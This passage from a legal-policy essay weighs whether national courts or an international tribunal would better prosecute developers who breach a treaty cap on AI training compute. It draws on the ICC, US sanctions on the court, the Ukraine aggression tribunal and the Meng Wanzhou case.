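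China is friendlier to international rules on AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. But it wants governments to supervise their own companies, and has given no sign that it would let a foreign judge do so.

The arrest of a Chinese technology executive in 2018 gives the best idea of what to expect. On December 1 Canadian police detained Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, as she changed planes in Vancouver, because the United States wanted her for bank fraud. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and in 2021 it tried both on spying charges. A court sentenced Spavor to 11 years in prison, but no verdict on Kovrig had been announced when both men flew home that September, after more than a thousand days in custody. Meng flew home the same day, after reaching an agreement with American prosecutors.

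Canada was acting on an extradition request from the United States, its closest ally, and had not charged Meng itself. The request concerned a conventional crime with a claimed link to the American banking system. Germany would have a weaker legal case against an AI engineer and, if the United States had also stayed out of the treaty, no comparable ally supporting it.

### If both countries had joined the treaty

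Supporters of an AI treaty could answer that all this evidence comes from disputes in which governments disagreed about the rules. If the United States and China had both accepted the treaty's limit, a developer who broke it would also be breaking the law at home. Neither government would have much reason to protect the developer, and both might welcome the arrest.

Universal jurisdiction works well against a developer acting alone. Governments seldom defend hijackers, and Langer found that courts were most willing to try people many states agreed should be punished. A treaty would create that agreement in advance. The home government would probably ask for the suspect back and hold the trial itself, which is how the system is supposed to work. Foreign courts would rarely need to hold trials, but their power to do so would keep the developer from escaping prosecution by moving abroad.

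The answer is much less convincing when the government is behind the training run. The United States had been a party to the Torture Convention for fifteen years when its diplomats pressed Spain over the Guantánamo complaint. By joining, it had accepted the definition of the crime and the duty to prosecute suspects, but this did not change what it wanted to protect.

An AI treaty could do better than the Torture Convention if its inspectors reported violations quickly, because a government would find it harder to defend a training run it had publicly promised to forbid. The treaty could also prohibit retaliation against a member that made a lawful arrest. But governments rarely admit that a tariff or detention is retaliation, and China denied that its detention of the two Canadians was connected to Meng's arrest. A government could also withdraw from the treaty before starting the run, which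 would again make its engineers nationals of a non-party state.

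## How National Courts Compare with an International Tribunal

Governments have pressured national courts one country at a time, so an international court may look like a safer place to try an AI development crime. Pearce argued in 2025 that anyone planning an AI moratorium should study the International Criminal Court. Bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly check what governments do, but a limit on training compute would also have to bind companies and researchers. The International Criminal Court is the leading example of states jointly enforcing international law against individuals.

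Pearce would borrow the International Criminal Court's rule of complementarity, under which national courts act first and the international court acts only when they fail. Pearce would also look to the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, which places demanding duties on member states to help with cases. Those duties would matter for AI because the data centre, the developers and the company may all be in different countries. Yet Pearce thinks states are unlikely to let an international criminal court deal with dangerous AI development.

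Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for an international criminal court for AI developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed agreements, cites a scheme for coordinated pauses, a framework convention and a multinational research consortium. An article in Lawfare proposes a court inside each AI company to interpret the ambiguous rules that the company's models follow, but that court could not punish anyone for building a model. The best evidence about an AI tribunal therefore comes from international courts set up for other crimes.

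### Time and cost

Most of the international and partly international criminal courts created since 1993 took at least four years to reach their first trial verdict.

| Court | Founding decision | First trial verdict | Years (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia tribunal | May 1993 | May 1997 | 4 |
| Rwanda tribunal | November 1994 | September 1998 | 4 |
| International Criminal Court | July 1998 | March 2012 | 14 |
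| Special Court for Sierra Leone | January 2002 | June 2007 | 5 |
| Special Tribunal for Lebanon | May 2007 | August 2020 | 13 |
| Chambers that tried Habré | August 2012 | May 2016 | 4 |

The UN Security Council created the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals by resolution, which saved years of negotiation, but the United States or China could veto a resolution to create an AI tribunal. The International Criminal Court was created by treaty. It took four years for sixty states to ratify the treaty, and nearly four more for the court to receive its first defendant.

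National courts already have judges, prisons and rules of procedure, so a party to an AI treaty would mainly have to amend its criminal code. A tribunal would take time to set up, though this would matter less if states founded it before anyone broke the limit. But international courts can be slow even after they are set up. Thomas Lubanga, the Congolese militia leader, spent six years in custody in The Hague before his verdict, while the Koblenz court convicted Anwar Raslan within three years of his arrest.

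The International Criminal Court's budget for 2025 was about 195 million euros, and by the end of that year it had convicted about ten people of its main crimes. National trials can be expensive too, and the defence in the Lundin case has asked for roughly 70 million euros. But a country pays for a trial only when it has a defendant, whereas the member states of an AI tribunal might pay for its building and staff for years before it had a case.

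### Arrests and the immunity of leaders

The International Criminal Court has no police and depends on its members to arrest suspects, which they sometimes refuse to do. Mongolia, a member, received Vladimir Putin in September 2024 despite the court's warrant for him, and Hungary received Benjamin Netanyahu in April 2025. The court does better when a suspect has lost power at home. In March 2025, after former president Rodrigo Duterte's family had fallen out with his successor, Philippine police arrested him and the government put him on a plane to The Hague the same day.

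A tribunal could still get hold of suspects more easily than national courts, because some states that protect their nationals from extradition, including Germany, can surrender them to an international court. If a German engineer broke the limit in Norway and flew home, Norway could not get him back, and the case would depend on German prosecutors. A tribunal could require Germany to hand him over.

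The larger difference is that national courts cannot try a sitting foreign president, but the International Court of Justice accepted in 2002 that certain international courts may. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, gives the leaders of its member states no immunity. If the president of a state that had joined an AI tribunal ordered a prohibited training run, only the tribunal could try that president before the end of the term. One of the main disputes between the United States and the International Criminal Court is whether the leaders of non-member states also lack immunity.

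### One offence in many courts

Even if an AI development crime were defined as a training run that exceeds 10^24 FLOP, judges would have to decide which computation counts toward that limit. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many attempted answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Producing the attempts can take more computation than learning from them. Unless the treaty said whether to count that computation, a German court might include it and treat as a crime a run that a French court would consider legal.

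National judges already disagree about less technical questions, such as which ministers have personal immunity. Ukrainian courts convicted several Russians and Ukrainians of aggression and have since refined their definition of the crime to match international law (Zubova 2026, *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression*). An AI tribunal with a single appeals chamber could settle such questions for every member. National courts would probably hear too few AI cases to develop a shared interpretation.

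The European Union deals with this problem without taking trials away from national courts. A judge in any member state who is unsure what an EU law means can ask the Court of Justice, whose answer binds courts throughout the Union. An AI treaty could copy this procedure, though answers usually take more than a year. Having the treaty's technical body publish counting rules before anyone starts a run would be faster, and developers would also know in advance what the law required.

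Expertise is a stronger reason for doing some of the work centrally. According to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, the evaluation group METR has described how complex and expensive it would be to investigate an AI company over a pattern of harmful conduct by its systems. Proving a breach of a compute limit would be easier, but Belgium's tiny war crimes team could hardly do it. A tribunal could employ people who can read training logs, but so could a technical body that lent its staff to national prosecutors, and states could set up that body without creating a court.

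### Whether a tribunal would look fairer

A conviction by an international tribunal with judges from several continents would look less like one government's attack on another's industry than a conviction by a court in Frankfurt would. But an international court can also appear biased. All of the International Criminal Court's investigations before 2016 concerned African countries, and Burundi left the court in 2017, the same year the African Union adopted a strategy for mass withdrawal.

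An AI tribunal would probably be accused of bias against the countries that lead in AI. Most of its likely defendants would be American or Chinese. If neither country joined, all the judges would come from states with less advanced AI industries, and Washington could portray the court as a way for weaker competitors to hold back stronger ones. National courts would face the same accusation in some cases, but a tribunal would face it in all of them.

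### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

An international AI tribunal might face US sanctions, as the International Criminal Court has. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, as part of a campaign against its investigations of Americans and Israelis. Courthouse News' *Sanctioned for justice* reports that the United States later sanctioned judges, a UN expert and Palestinian groups that collect evidence. Banks outside the United States closed some officials' accounts. Amazon suspended the accounts of one judge's friend after the friend used the site to send the judge a Christmas present. Newsday reports that Microsoft cancelled Khan's work email address.

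In August 2026 the United States sanctioned the president of the International Criminal Court, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer (AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026)). On October 9 it sanctioned the court itself. Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’* that the measures cut the court off from dollars, American financial services and American technology companies, and give US businesses six months to end their dealings with it. They take full effect on April 7, 2027.

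The court's annual meeting had already moved from New York to The Hague, partly because sanctioned officials could not have attended there (ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026)). Three judges are suing the US government (MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*). The European Union has a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. It had not yet used the statute for the court in early November, when Reboul (2026) urged it to do so in *The Clock Is Ticking*.

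Washington's central demand is that the International Criminal Court try only nationals of its member states (van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). An AI tribunal would face the same demand first. On December 7, the court's 125 members unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to 11 states to seek relief from US sanctions, and they did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power over political and military leaders (van den Berg (2026), in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*).

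Belgium agreed to cut back its law ten days after the United States threatened to block funding for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels, while the International Criminal Court has kept its jurisdiction through 22 months of sanctions. One reason is that the court's member states cannot quickly change its powers. Most amendments to the Rome Statute need ratification by seven-eighths of the members, currently 110 states, whereas Belgium needed only a majority in parliament to change its law. An international tribunal would therefore be much better than a single national court at keeping its legal powers under pressure.

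An international tribunal would be harder to keep running than prosecutions in national courts. One American decision may cripple every case before the International Criminal Court, but the United States would have to pressure twelve governments to stop AI prosecutions in twelve countries. An AI tribunal would also be unusually easy to disrupt because its investigators would probably rely on American software, cloud services and experts. Officials interviewed for the report that Courthouse News describes warned that governments could also use the same tactic against national judges, and the United States had already done so to Brazil's Alexandre de Moraes.

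Judges from weaker countries may be sanctioned first. Judge Solomy Balungi Bossa of Uganda said that the United States initially sanctioned her and a Peruvian colleague, but not the Canadian, British and Polish judges on the same bench. In a system of national courts, the country holding the suspect would face such pressure alone.

### Complementarity with no court behind it

Under Article 17 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court must leave a case to a state that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. Delaying without good reason or holding a sham trial to protect the suspect counts as unwillingness. In 2013 the judges let Libya try Abdullah al-Senussi, Muammar Gaddafi's former intelligence chief. They kept the case against Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, because a militia was holding him and the government could not bring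 him to court.

Without an international court, national courts would have to judge one another. Suppose the United States had joined the AI treaty, Germany arrested the engineer from Texas, and American prosecutors then announced their own investigation. A German judge would have to decide whether it was genuine. Spanish law already gives Spain's Supreme Court this power. But a German ruling that American prosecutors were acting in bad faith would not bind the United States, and the German government would have a strong interest in avoiding such a ruling. Belgium took the easier course in 2003 and sent the complaint against Tommy Franks to the United States.

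Without an international tribunal, states would also lose a reason to prosecute crimes themselves. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor kept Colombia under examination for 17 years and ended the examination in 2021, after the country had created a special court for crimes in its civil war. Colombia had its own reasons to create the court, so it is hard to say how much the examination contributed. Still, a government that expects an international court to take over a case has a reason to hold a real trial. If only foreign national courts can take over, the government may prefer to threaten them rather than hold a trial.

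A deadline could replace some of what the international court does. The six treaty clauses proposed earlier could gain a seventh:

> 7. A Party may claim the case within 30 days of an arrest if the run took place in its territory or the suspect is its national. If it has not brought charges within three months, the Party holding the suspect shall proceed.

The German judge does not have to assess American motives under the clause, because anyone can check whether prosecutors have filed charges. But a government could still file charges and let them lapse after the suspect came home, and someone outside both countries would have to rule on that.

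### A special tribunal, as for Ukraine

A group of states could also create its own court. The closest example is the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine, which is meant to try the leaders most responsible for Russia's invasion. The International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over the crime of aggression in this case.

About 40 states met 14 times between January 2023 and March 2025 to design the Special Tribunal for Ukraine (European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2026). Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, signed the founding agreement in June 2025. In May 2026, 36 countries and the EU declared that they intended to join the committee that will fund the tribunal and elect its judges (Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for Ukraine*). The Netherlands will host the first phase. The European Commission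 has promised 10 million euros to help set up the tribunal (Particle.news' *Council of Europe Approves Plan to Launch Special Tribunal on Russia’s Aggression*).

The tribunal is not yet operating. On November 25, 2026, Ukraine became the tenth state to complete its national procedures for joining the committee, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden were among the other nine, but Germany and France were not. Under the plan the Commission described in March, the committee's agreement takes effect only when more than 16 members have joined, the budget is acceptable and the largest contributors consent. The tribunal still has no judges nearly five years after the invasion, and AI developers could train several generations of models in that time.

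The tribunal also cannot try Putin while he is president because he has immunity, though investigators may build a case against him (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Could Putin Stand Trial for Invading Ukraine?*, 2026). The main advantage of an international court is the power to try sitting leaders, but a special tribunal for AI would have that power only if its founders were bolder than Ukraine's allies.

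An international tribunal would also need a legal basis. The international lawyer Marc Weller argues in *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that if each state may try foreigners for atrocities committed abroad, states should be able to pool that power in a court. This is persuasive for war crimes. But neither Germany nor France has the power to try Texan engineers for an AI development crime, so they could not pool it, and the dispute about people from non-party states would return.

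*A Significant Precedent* (Schophaus, 2026) contrasts this delegation theory with the view that international courts exercise their own right to punish. The Ukraine tribunal relies on delegation. Ukraine has ordinary territorial jurisdiction over an attack on its soil and can delegate that jurisdiction to a court, but no party to an AI treaty would have territorial jurisdiction over a training run in Texas. The other theory would support an AI tribunal only if the international community as a whole had accepted AI development as a crime.

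The United States might object to a tribunal even more than to a German trial. Weller describes a long-standing principle that no state has to submit to an international mechanism it has not accepted. A tribunal would therefore make the non-party problem harder to solve.

### A regional court or prosecutor

States in one region could set up a court more easily than the whole world could, though Africa's experience is discouraging. In 2014 the African Union adopted the Malabo Protocol, which would let a regional court try international crimes and several other crimes, including corruption and trafficking in hazardous waste. Unlike the International Criminal Court, the African court could convict companies, which would be useful in AI cases. But the protocol shields serving heads of state and other senior officials from prosecution, and it has never come close to the fifteen ratifications it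 needs.

The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which began work in 2021, is a more practical model. It investigates fraud against the EU budget and prosecutes it in ordinary national courts. A similar prosecutor for AI could employ specialists and choose cases by the same standard in every country, and no single justice ministry could order it to drop one. EU leaders would have to agree unanimously to give the existing office this task, and any of them might fear American retaliation.

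### National trials with shared support

A less ambitious plan would leave trials to national courts and share the investigative work. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, already supports shared investigations on Ukraine. Since 2022 it has been able to store and analyse evidence of international crimes. In July 2023 it opened a centre where prosecutors from Ukraine and five EU countries build cases on the crime of aggression together. This let them start work long before the special tribunal had judges, and the tribunal's statute allows it to receive their evidence.

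A technical body for AI could keep the inspectors' records, as proposed earlier, and calculate the training compute for whichever court had the suspect. Its figure should not bind the judges, because defendants must be able to challenge the evidence against them. But if every court began from the same calculation, their verdicts would be less likely to conflict. The body could begin work as soon as the treaty took effect. If states later agreed on a tribunal, the tribunal could use the body's files.

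The International Court of Justice could settle disputes between governments, such as whether a state had let charges lapse to protect a developer. It cannot convict anyone, but it can issue temporary orders quickly. When South Africa accused Israel of genocide in Gaza in December 2023, the court issued such an order four weeks later. An order to stop a training programme could come much sooner than any criminal verdict. But only the Security Council could enforce the order, and the United States or China could veto enforcement.

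The court also needs both governments' consent, normally through a clause in the treaty. The United States and China joined the Torture Convention but opted out of the clause that let Belgium sue Senegal. An AI treaty would have to forbid such opt-outs, or the court could not hear a case against either of the countries where most leading developers work.
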